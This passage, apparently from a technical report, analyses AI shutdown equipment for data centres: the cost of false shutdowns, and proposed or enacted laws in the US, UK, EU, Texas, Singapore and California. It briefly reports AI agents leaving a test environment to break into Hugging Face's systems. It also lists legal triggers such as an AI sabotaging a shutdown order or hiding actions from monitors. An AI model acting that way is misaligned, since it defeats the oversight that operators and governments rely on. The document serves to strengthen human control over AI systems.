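Stopping by default costs $2.85 million a year more in false shutdowns and saves 0.0008 × *H*. It is worthwhile only if *H*, the harm from a failed shutdown, is more than about $3.6 billion. If better links and longer grace periods cut false shutdowns to one every five years, the threshold falls to about $560 million. If emergencies are ten times rarer, both thresholds are ten times higher.

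The calculation measures all harm in money and leaves out injuries from a false shutdown, which could occur if a hospital depends on the site. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards. Frequent false shutdowns would also tempt staff to bypass the breakers, raising the chance of failure, which the table treats as constant.

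Easy access makes false activations more likely. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Railways accept this because any passenger may be the first to see a danger, and the average false alarm delayed that operator's trains by only about 19 minutes.

The same reasoning favours different defaults for different units at the example site. Stopping one copy of a model for an hour costs $24 in computing. At the rates in the table, stopping it by default is worthwhile if a failure would cause more than about $28,500 of harm. This supports the earlier rule that an unanswered alert stops a test workload, while the whole site keeps running until three key holders order it to stop.

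## Checking a design against proposed shutdown and logging laws

A site that passes its own trials may still fail to meet a future law. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a builder to install AI shutdown equipment in a data centre. However, legislators have proposed several shutdown and record-keeping duties. Most would fall on the companies that run models, which would then need the building to support those functions.

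### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It is still a bill, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described it in September as at a very early stage. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites as reasons for the bill the recent Hugging Face attack and the June cutoff of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had to use an export law.

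Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the duties apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system that the bill covers, or a product that includes one;
- it offers that system to others, for example as a hosted service;
- with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The example model's 28-day training run uses 33.6 million accelerator-hours, which cost $100.8 million at the assumed price of $3 each, just over the threshold. At $2.90 each, they would cost $97.4 million, and the bill would not cover the model. Development probably includes failed experiments as well as the final run, so the developer should keep a running total of accelerator-hours for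 each model from the first experiment.

Read literally, the revenue condition would miss new models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The homeland security secretary could correct this when updating both definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

The bill sets no standards for buildings. A firm that only runs a data centre and rents out space would normally have no duties under the bill. A developer that rents machines would therefore need either software that can stop its model without the landlord's help or a contract that entitles it to use the landlord's circuit breakers.

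### What the bill would require

The secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would have to issue a rule within 90 days requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from answering users;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The example site can do most of this with its gateway and stopping program. It can't suspend a pattern of use, such as many unconnected accounts asking for help with the same attack, because the gateway checks who sent a request but doesn't compare requests across accounts. That would require an additional classifier. The list doesn't mention training, although "shut down" could include it.

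The secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The government would have 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary technical standards, so companies could spend three months under a binding rule before receiving detailed guidance on how to meet it.

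In an emergency, the secretary could order a company to take proportionate action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
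- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitor could therefore qualify, though the response would still have to be proportionate.

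The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for stopping the system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". CISA would then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. At the example site, the meters on the UPS outputs would provide good evidence for that review.

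Preserving the weights is easy, because the stored model survives a shutdown. Telemetry is harder to preserve, because the example site deletes fast current traces within a day and most other measurements after 180 days. The site needs a single command that suspends every automatic deletion. At 6.8 terabytes a day, each extra 30 days of records would fill eight drives and cost €4,000.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Nonpublic information it submits, such as drawings of shutdown equipment, would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

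### Appeals and fines

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

A mistaken order could therefore last seven days before the company received an answer. If it closed the whole example site, the lost computing would cost $25.2 million. Being able to stop one hall separately would reduce that loss to $2.5 million if the model occupied only that hall.

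Fines could reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is more than five times what the example site earns in a day, but it might not deter a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day.

Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption would probably cover a breaker that failed a drill and was working again a week later. It gives companies a reason to look for faults.

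### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered it. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was structured testing, and the government could have replied that an attack on a real company is outside any test. The bill partly supports the government's reading because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

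The example site's rules already cover test workloads, so staff there would not have to settle the legal question before acting.

Two other US bills that are not yet law, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, also concern emergency intervention. For a designer, the important points in any such bill are whether it regulates the developer or the building, how small a unit an order can target, and whether it sets a deadline. The example site has separate controls for one copy, one model, one hall and the whole site, so its operator could probably carry out an order at any of these levels.

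### New clause 12 in the British bill

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber rules to data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill covers sites whose computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs. The example site would be far above both thresholds. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee the data centres covered. The bill's definition of a data centre service includes the electricity supply and cooling.

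The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the bill, in an amendment called new clause 12. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored it, including two Conservatives. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) gives the text, under which ministers could make regulations allowing the secretary of state to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The regulations would also have to impose four kinds of duty on operators of data centres that train or run AI:

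| Duty in new clause 12 | What the example site has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Possess or install the equipment needed to comply | Breakers downstream of the batteries, and a stopping program | Changes only if the regulations set a different standard |
| Provide a secure channel for the secretary of state's directions | Signed orders from five key holders | A way to receive and authenticate a direction |
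| Hold regular emergency exercises | Hall drills every four months | Drills that begin with a message from the government |
| Complete a review before reopening, with incident reports and measures to prevent a repeat | Restart rules for each workload | The same rules for a restart of the whole site |

The simplest channel would deliver the direction to the control room, authenticated like any other remote order, for the key holders to carry out. Giving the government its own key to the breakers would be faster, but anyone who stole that key might be able to shut down every site that accepted it. The clause doesn't require such a key, because it describes exercises in which operators receive a direction and implement it.

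Breaking these rules would be a criminal offence, although the clause doesn't set the penalty. If the secretary of state reasonably believed that an operator was committing an offence or about to commit one, the regulations could allow officials to close the premises or turn off the systems. The example site should therefore keep written instructions beside its local control, so that an official unfamiliar with the building doesn't cut off the cooling first.

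The operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements, add others or order compensation. The secretary of state would have to report to Parliament within seven days of directing a shutdown, but the clause sets no time limit for the shutdown itself.

A less prominent provision, which could have mattered most to builders, would have required the secretary of state to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help sites comply. A planning authority could then have raised the issue of shutdown equipment before construction, when it is cheapest to include.

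The clause's definition of an emergency also has a gap. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre caused or contributed to a compromise of regulated systems, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. "Used or deployed" means available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model still in training or internal testing may be available to neither. The minister might therefore have no power to shut down a training site, even though the duty to install equipment would apply there.

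### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs considered new clause 12 on 16 June 2026, along with many other changes to the bill. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel saying that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them.

Other speakers mentioned kill switches as a threat. The chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, warned that hostile use of such a switch in connected devices could be devastating across several sectors. They were worried about equipment that a foreign supplier could secretly disable. That concern is compatible with supporting a domestic shutdown power, but it is a good reason to require suppliers to disclose every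 remote control, as the example site's chip order does.

New clause 11, another amendment in the debate, would require operators to test their systems periodically, record the results and repairs, and give these records to the regulator on request. The example site's drill records would meet much of this requirement. Amendment 6, from the same debate, would require the national incident-response team to send technical information about incidents involving machine learning to the AI Security Institute, a government research body, within 72 hours.

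The Commons did not add Sobel's shutdown power to the bill. In early September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. According to TechRadar, he called it a last resort that would give the government a democratically accountable way to stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. Sobel also planned a separate AI Security Bill that would effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI.

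The government rejected the amendment later that month. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. The government also said that companies are responsible for making their products safe, that the bill would already improve data centre security, and that any further measures would have to be proportionate.

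Clement-Jones argued that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". The government's main argument doesn't rebut this, because the proposed power was for emergencies and didn't depend on stopping AI everywhere. If a dangerous system is running in a British data centre, shutting down that site could limit the harm even if other copies exist.

The government's argument is stronger when the model runs abroad. Many British firms depend on American models, and a breaker in a British data centre cannot stop a model running in Texas. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

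An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a different objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. He argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that switching everything off to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He would rather identify every credential and network path the agent can reach, then revoke only that agent's access. This is good advice for most incidents, but new clause 12 would also have let a minister stop one AI system and leave the rest of the site running. Revoking access may fail if the agent has found credentials that nobody listed.

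### The British government's own amendments

The government had meanwhile proposed a different power to disable equipment. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), dated 4 September, includes "vendor-related directions" aimed at risky suppliers. A minister could order a provider of essential services to stop using, remove, disable or modify another company's products if their use could threaten national security.

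This procedure is too slow for a runaway AI system. Regulations would first have to name the organisation or its type, normally with Parliament's approval. In urgent cases ministers could make the regulations at once, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. Each direction would also have to allow a reasonable time to comply. The minister would have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, unless national security prevented it.

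A direction could still disrupt a data centre. If it covered one maker's network switches, the example site could stay open only where it had another maker's switches. The inventory should therefore record the supplier of each component as well as the models it runs.

On 12 October, the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It also planned to examine how organisations could identify and report near misses, while two government bodies worked on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

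A new government clause followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Further regulations and a consultation with industry would supply the details.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause goes much further than this suggests. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The rules could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. She objects that Parliament would have only about one day, 26 October, to examine the clause. She also warns of delays, citing research that found developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of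 model releases in the UK compared with the US.

Her concern about scrutiny is reasonable, because much of the clause's effect depends on regulations that ministers would write later. The clause would partly help establish what an AI system did, but it could not replace new clause 12, because powers to inspect and test a system do not include the power to shut it down. A data centre preparing for the clause should record near misses, such as an agent that reached a forbidden address but did no damage, and be ready to give inspectors the relevant logs.

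Peers also proposed giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, and one proposed a single cyber regulator. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government was resisting the proposal for a single regulator.

### California's vetoed bill and the governor's order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. For most new models, the duty would have applied only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

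SB 1047 also dealt with data centres directly, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. It applied to any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The example site would just have qualified:

*50,000 accelerators × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second*

If a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity, log the time and network address of each access, and be able to shut down the resources that customer was using. The example site's separate halls, tenant records and stopping program would meet these requirements. Cluster operators could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

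Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and could miss smaller models put to dangerous uses. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived the idea of an emergency shutoff and called for continuing independent verification of it. An executive order directs state agencies, so fining private data centres would normally take legislation, although the state can include conditions in its own contracts. To prepare for independent verification, an operator should let an outside body watch drills, choose which hall to test and read the meters itself.

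### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is already law, but its clearest shutdown requirement applies to individual AI applications. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or to manage critical infrastructure, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. These systems must also record events automatically, and the firms that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Firms that violate these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties begin to apply in December 2027.

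The Act puts these duties on the firms that supply and use AI systems, so an operator that only houses their machines would face them mainly through its contracts with customers. A recruitment firm, for example, could satisfy the stop duty with a button in its own software, while the data centre continued to run everything else.

The example site deletes most measurements after 180 days, slightly short of the six-month minimum, since six months is always between 181 and 184 days. The Act's minimum applies to an AI system's own event logs, not power readings, but one retention period for everything is easier to manage. Extending it to 190 days would take three more drives, costing about €1,500.

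Different rules apply to the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. As TechRadar notes, Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks continuously, protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents promptly, but doesn't mention a shutdown button. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but this wouldn't necessarily stop a data centre from running it, because the developer could comply by cutting off only its European customers.

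### Who can cut the power in the United States

According to Colgan and colleagues, if the US government concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. If the companies refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting grid power a weak backstop at best, because data centres have backup power, the government's legal powers are uncertain and the right building is hard to find.

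Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act already lets the energy secretary order power companies to generate and deliver electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. Congress wrote it mainly to keep electricity flowing, so using it to disconnect one customer would invite a legal challenge.

Colgan and colleagues are concerned with a moderately dangerous system in an identifiable building, where the legal obstacles would still matter, rather than an emergency so severe that officials would disregard the law. The sites that could run such a system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than training sites.

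They criticise current policy proposals for settling who should decide to stop a system, but not how anyone would do it. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, specifies which officials would decide, whom they would consult and how a company could appeal. But if a company refused an order or lost control of its model, the government could only impose fines or go to court, because the bill doesn't authorise an official to open a breaker.

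The bill would also work poorly in Colgan and colleagues' example of the adapted model in a colocation data centre. The mid-sized firm running it would probably earn too little for the bill to apply, and an order to the original developer would not reach the adapted copy.

The criticism applies less to new clause 12, which covered equipment, communications, exercises and direct intervention by officials. But the clause left the technical standard to later regulations, so a builder could not have used it to work out where to put the breakers or how quickly they had to open.

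None of these measures sets a time limit as strict as the example site's, which is five minutes to shut down one workload and 30 minutes to shut down the whole site. A government order would probably take longer to arrive than a decision by the site's own staff. The operator should therefore treat government orders as a backup for its own procedures, and its contracts should let a developer, a tenant or an outside monitor request a shutdown without waiting for a government order.

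| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Design features it would require | What the example site would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill | Control by user, pattern of use and model; preserved weights and telemetry; evidence that the system stopped | A classifier for patterns of use, and a command that suspends deletion |
| AI Emergency Button Act and Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Bills | Dependent on the final text; separate controls for a model, a hall and the site are the safest preparation | Probably nothing in the building |
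| New clause 12 and the Lords amendment (UK) | Not adopted; the government rejected the idea | For new clause 12: shutdown equipment, a secure government channel, exercises and a review before restarting | The channel, instructions for officials and a site restart review |
| Vendor-related directions (UK) | Government proposal | A way to disable one supplier's products without closing the site | Suppliers' names in the inventory |
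| October AI clause (UK) | Government proposal, with details left to later regulations | Incident records and access for inspectors | A record of near misses |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Shutdown of one customer's resources, with identity and access logs | Nothing |
| Governor's order (California) | Issued in September 2026 | An emergency shutoff that outsiders can verify repeatedly | Drills that an independent body chooses and observes |
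| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties do not apply yet | A stop function and six months of logs for high-risk systems; protection for the most powerful models' infrastructure | Ten more days of log retention |
| Power cut by US authorities | No fast legal route | Breakers downstream of backup power that the operator can open itself | Contract terms on who can request a shutdown |

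## Checking a design against conditions on construction, grid connection and chip sales

The AI Kill Switch Act and the EU AI Act mainly regulate the firms that make or use models, and they affect a data centre only through those firms' contracts. An authority that grants building permission, grid connections or export licences deals directly with the people who build and equip the site. It can withhold approval until the plans include the features it wants.

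### Why permission is the cheap moment

An applicant has no customers to interrupt and can still change where the breakers go by revising the drawings. In the earlier retrofit example, adding breakers downstream of the batteries cost $3 million in equipment and labour and another $10.8 million in lost computing. If the designer learns of the condition before the switchgear is ordered, the project avoids the lost computing and probably some of the labour.

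The applicant also wants the permission badly. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes a proposal by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, that data centres above 40 megawatts post refundable security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt until they are connected. The example site would have to post £23.8 million to £71.3 million. A developer willing to tie up that much money for a connection probably wouldn't abandon the project over breakers that cost a few million pounds.

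But a condition on grid connection has to be set early. Ofgem also wants developers in the queue to prove that they have procured electrical equipment with long delivery times, so a site's switchgear may already be built by the time the site is ready to connect. An inspector who then found the breakers on the wrong side of the batteries would be asking for a retrofit. After connection, the authority loses most of its bargaining power unless the operator also needs a licence that it could lose.

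### Texas Senate Bill 6

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 electricity law, is the closest thing to a shutdown requirement for data-centre buildings. It applies where ERCOT operates the grid, which is most of the state. Two of its provisions matter most to a designer.

One provision, on backup power, applies to new or expanded connections that take a single site above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission may lower. Customers with these connections must tell their utility about on-site backup generators that can serve at least half of the site's demand. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order the customer either to run those generators or to cut its load.

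The other deals with disconnection and applies to customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, with no 75-megawatt minimum. Before connecting such a customer, the utility needs a procedure for curtailing the customer's load during "firm load shed", the last-resort power cuts that keep a grid from collapsing. The procedure includes "the installation of any necessary equipment or technology". The law doesn't name a device, but a breaker that the utility can open remotely would satisfy it, and a signal to the customer's own controls probably would too. The utility has to coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible. Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt.

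In Texas, the example site would exceed the 75-megawatt threshold, and its diesel generators can carry the full load. If ERCOT ordered the site to run its generators or cut its load, the operator could start them and keep all 50,000 accelerators computing for 48 hours. That would satisfy the law, because it would take 100 megawatts of demand off the grid. Opening a remote breaker at the substation would have the same result, because the breaker would be upstream of the batteries.

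The law also creates a voluntary scheme in which ERCOT pays large customers to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. For new large loads that share a site with an existing power station, the commission can make load reductions a condition of approval. Wilden (2026) reports that the commission did so in July for an AI data centre, which must cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies (*Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

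### How Texas is carrying out the law

The commission adopted its connection standards on 18 September 2026. It had softened its March draft by removing a non-refundable fee and extending the deadlines for drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The connection queue gives the state considerable leverage. On 3 August, for example, the governor ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue before any more could proceed (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals*).

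ERCOT is also building a system for sending curtailment orders. Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, says the first version will cover data centres that share a site with a power station, and later versions will add sites with at least 50 per cent backup. ERCOT was aiming for a basic version in June 2026, subject to approval of the market rules.

A separate rule requires large computing loads to stay connected through disturbances in voltage and frequency. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives 9 July as the rule's approval date and 1 August as its start date. A deliberate shutdown that coincided with a voltage dip could look like a breach, so the operator should agree with the utility on how to report such shutdowns and keep the signed shutdown order as evidence.

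Texas also lets a site draw more than its firm power allowance if it always follows the instructions of the grid operator, ERCOT, including instructions to use less. This arrangement is part of "Batch Zero", the state's new procedure for studying large connections together. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* explains that ERCOT doesn't guarantee the extra power. A government could offer similar terms to sites with tested shutdown equipment, and developers short of power might volunteer.

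### Federal rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity trade between states, told six regional grid operators in June 2026 to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. All six have filed proposals. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that these cover fees, studies, upgrade costs, and service for customers that can reduce their demand on request. The proposals vary by region and don't set a national standard.

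FERC has also limited what a grid operator can require of large customers. It rejected PJM's plan to make new ones either line up extra power or lose supply first in an emergency, because it considered such choices a matter for the states, FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports. It did let PJM start a registry of large loads on 12 October. The registry could help officials find a building in an emergency, but it records electricity use and doesn't identify the models running there.

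The enforceable standards that NERC has to submit by 31 December are likewise about keeping the grid stable.

### Adapting grid rules to an AI emergency

| | Texas grid rules | What an AI emergency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shortage of electricity | A finding that a system is dangerous |
| Who decides | ERCOT, through the utility | An authority that can judge evidence about AI |
| Acceptable response | Run on backup power or cut load | Stop the computers |
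| Position of the breaker | Upstream of the batteries is enough | Downstream of every battery |
| Proof | The utility's meter | A meter on the computers' side |
| Smallest unit | The site's grid load | One hall, or one workload |

Any change to what triggers a disconnection should come from legislators. A grid operator that disconnected a customer because of a model's behaviour would be using a power meant for shortages, and FERC's answer to PJM suggests that even choosing which customers to cut off in a shortage is legally sensitive.

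The physical changes are smaller. ERCOT's system could carry a second command, wired at the data centre to the breakers that feed the racks. The command has to be separate because if the same signal meant both "leave the grid" and "stop computing", every electricity shortage would halt the example site, at a cost of $150,000 an hour.

Gaps in coverage would be harder to fix. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, a site just under 75 megawatts holds about 37,500 accelerators and could train the example model in 37 days. Sites that generate all their own power also escape conditions on grid connection. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) notes that a facility with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though it may still have to register with the state. A strict shutdown condition on grid connections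 would give developers one more reason to go off-grid, so a government that wanted to cover every site would also have to attach the condition to building permits or operating licences.

### Singapore's licences

Singapore has chosen operating licences. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, and The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* describes two kinds of licence:

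- A data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 10 megawatts must have a "foundational digital infrastructure" licence. So must a cloud company that earns more than S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years.
- A data centre whose computing equipment uses at least 3 megawatts must have a licence that sets standards for energy efficiency.

Holders of the infrastructure licence have to protect their sites and systems, plan for continuity and recovery, and report certain cyber incidents and disruptions to the regulator. A holder that fails to meet the security and continuity duties can be fined S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Regulations and codes of practice will set out the details.

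The newspaper's account doesn't mention any duty to be able to stop an AI workload. The continuity duties are meant to keep essential operations going through fires, floods and power cuts, so an operator with shutdown breakers would have to persuade the regulator that the breakers don't make the service less reliable. The trial results and false-activation estimates described earlier would help. A deliberate shutdown might also count as a disruption that the operator has to report.

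The codes of practice are the obvious place to add a shutdown requirement, provided the new law allows conditions for that purpose. Tan Kiat How, the minister who took the bill through parliament, said licence conditions can include promises about jobs and investment. If the regulator has that much discretion, it could probably also ask operators to carry out a shutdown drill.

### The British bill and the Data Centre Covenant

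The 1-megawatt threshold in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is equivalent to roughly 500 accelerators, enough to run about 60 copies of the example model, so the bill would cover many sites that fall below the 75-megawatt Texas threshold. According to Mondaq, it would apply to any operator that serves the UK, wherever the operator is based. The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill could require technology providers to tell customers about significant incidents.

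Operators would also have to register. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), a minister said an operator would have three months from designation to give the regulator its name, address and contact details, and seven days to report any change. An opposition spokesman said the government currently has limited information about the sector. In an emergency, a register with a working telephone number would save time that officials might otherwise spend finding out who runs a building. It would be more useful if it also recorded who is authorised to open the breakers.

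According to Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, one of the government's amendments would let ministers set up a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them. Officials could use such a review to ask whether a supplier can disable the equipment remotely. None of this is a power to stop AI workloads, which the government rejected along with new clause 12 and its successor in the Lords.

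The Data Centre Covenant, published on 28 October, offers faster grid connections in return for good conduct. Legal 500 lists the covenant's five tests: paying a fair share of energy costs, investing in the local community, meeting environmental standards, creating jobs and using British suppliers, and strengthening national security. The security test covers secure computing for public services, sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, and cyber standards above the legal baseline. None of the tests, as Legal 500 summarises them, covers stopping AI workloads.

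The Covenant is policy, not law. The government encourages every data centre to meet the tests, but only sites seeking "strategic" status have to. The government has not yet defined that status, so a shutdown test would be fairly easy to add. A draft planning statement published the same day would make several of the tests criteria for judging larger projects in England, although the ones Legal 500 names concern energy and grid commitments.

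As a reward under the Covenant, "exceptionally strategic" projects could get approval for temporary on-site power while they wait for a grid connection. This would complicate a shutdown because the shutdown command would also have to disconnect the temporary supply, which designers could easily leave off the drawings.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would place a condition on accelerator sales. Chipmakers would have to track where their advanced processors are and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

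Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. It would give the commerce secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations, and location checks based on signal timing. Rehman points out that any one of these would satisfy the requirement, and objects that "periodic" inspections could give a firm time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and unannounced inspections would address it.

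In early December the act was still a bill, but close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act could still fail to become law, because lobbying led by Nvidia got another chip measure removed from last year's defence bill.

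The committee's text covers exported chips, so it would place no new duty on a site in Texas that bought its accelerators in the United States. The inventory and serial-number checks described earlier would prepare an operator in Singapore or Britain for an inspection. Location signals need an outside connection, which responders would cut in an emergency. The operator should therefore record when and why the connection was cut, so that nobody assumes the chips were stolen when their signals stop.

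The act wouldn't help anyone stop a workload. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause from an earlier version under which the act should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch". That clause would not forbid chipmakers from offering a kill switch, but it gives them no reason to offer one.

### Withdrawn export rules and checks on cloud customers

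US governments have tried broader conditions. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme that let overseas data centres receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment, once US officials had reviewed their security. In January 2025 it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have let approved companies place large numbers of accelerators in most countries if they reported regularly and met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff. These conditions were meant to prevent theft and smuggling. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule shows that a government can write detailed requirements for a building into a chip licence, but an operator shouldn't design a site around one rule, because the next administration may cancel it.

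Export conditions also miss customers who rent computing capacity instead of buying chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks do, and to monitor high-risk AI workloads. It cites two bills as important steps, the ENFORCE Act and H.R. 4683, but neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. The White House has since added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese access through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). That bill is also in the defence package.

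The most detailed proposal came from the Commerce Department in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict accounts held by particular foreign customers or in particular countries, which is the closest any of these measures comes to stopping a workload. In September 2024 the department proposed a separate rule requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners to report very large clusters. In January 2025, when neither proposal was final, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirements.

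The example site's tenant records and scheduler logs already contain most of the information such rules would require. A cloud company would still struggle to recognise a run that a customer had split between providers. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 31 million accelerator-hours. If four firms shared it equally, each would supply under 8 million, and none would see a run near the threshold.

### Existing sites and new ones

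| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of existing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Texas curtailment equipment | Law | Exempt if connected by the end of 2025 |
| Texas connection standards | Law, with rules adopted in September | Exempt until they expand |
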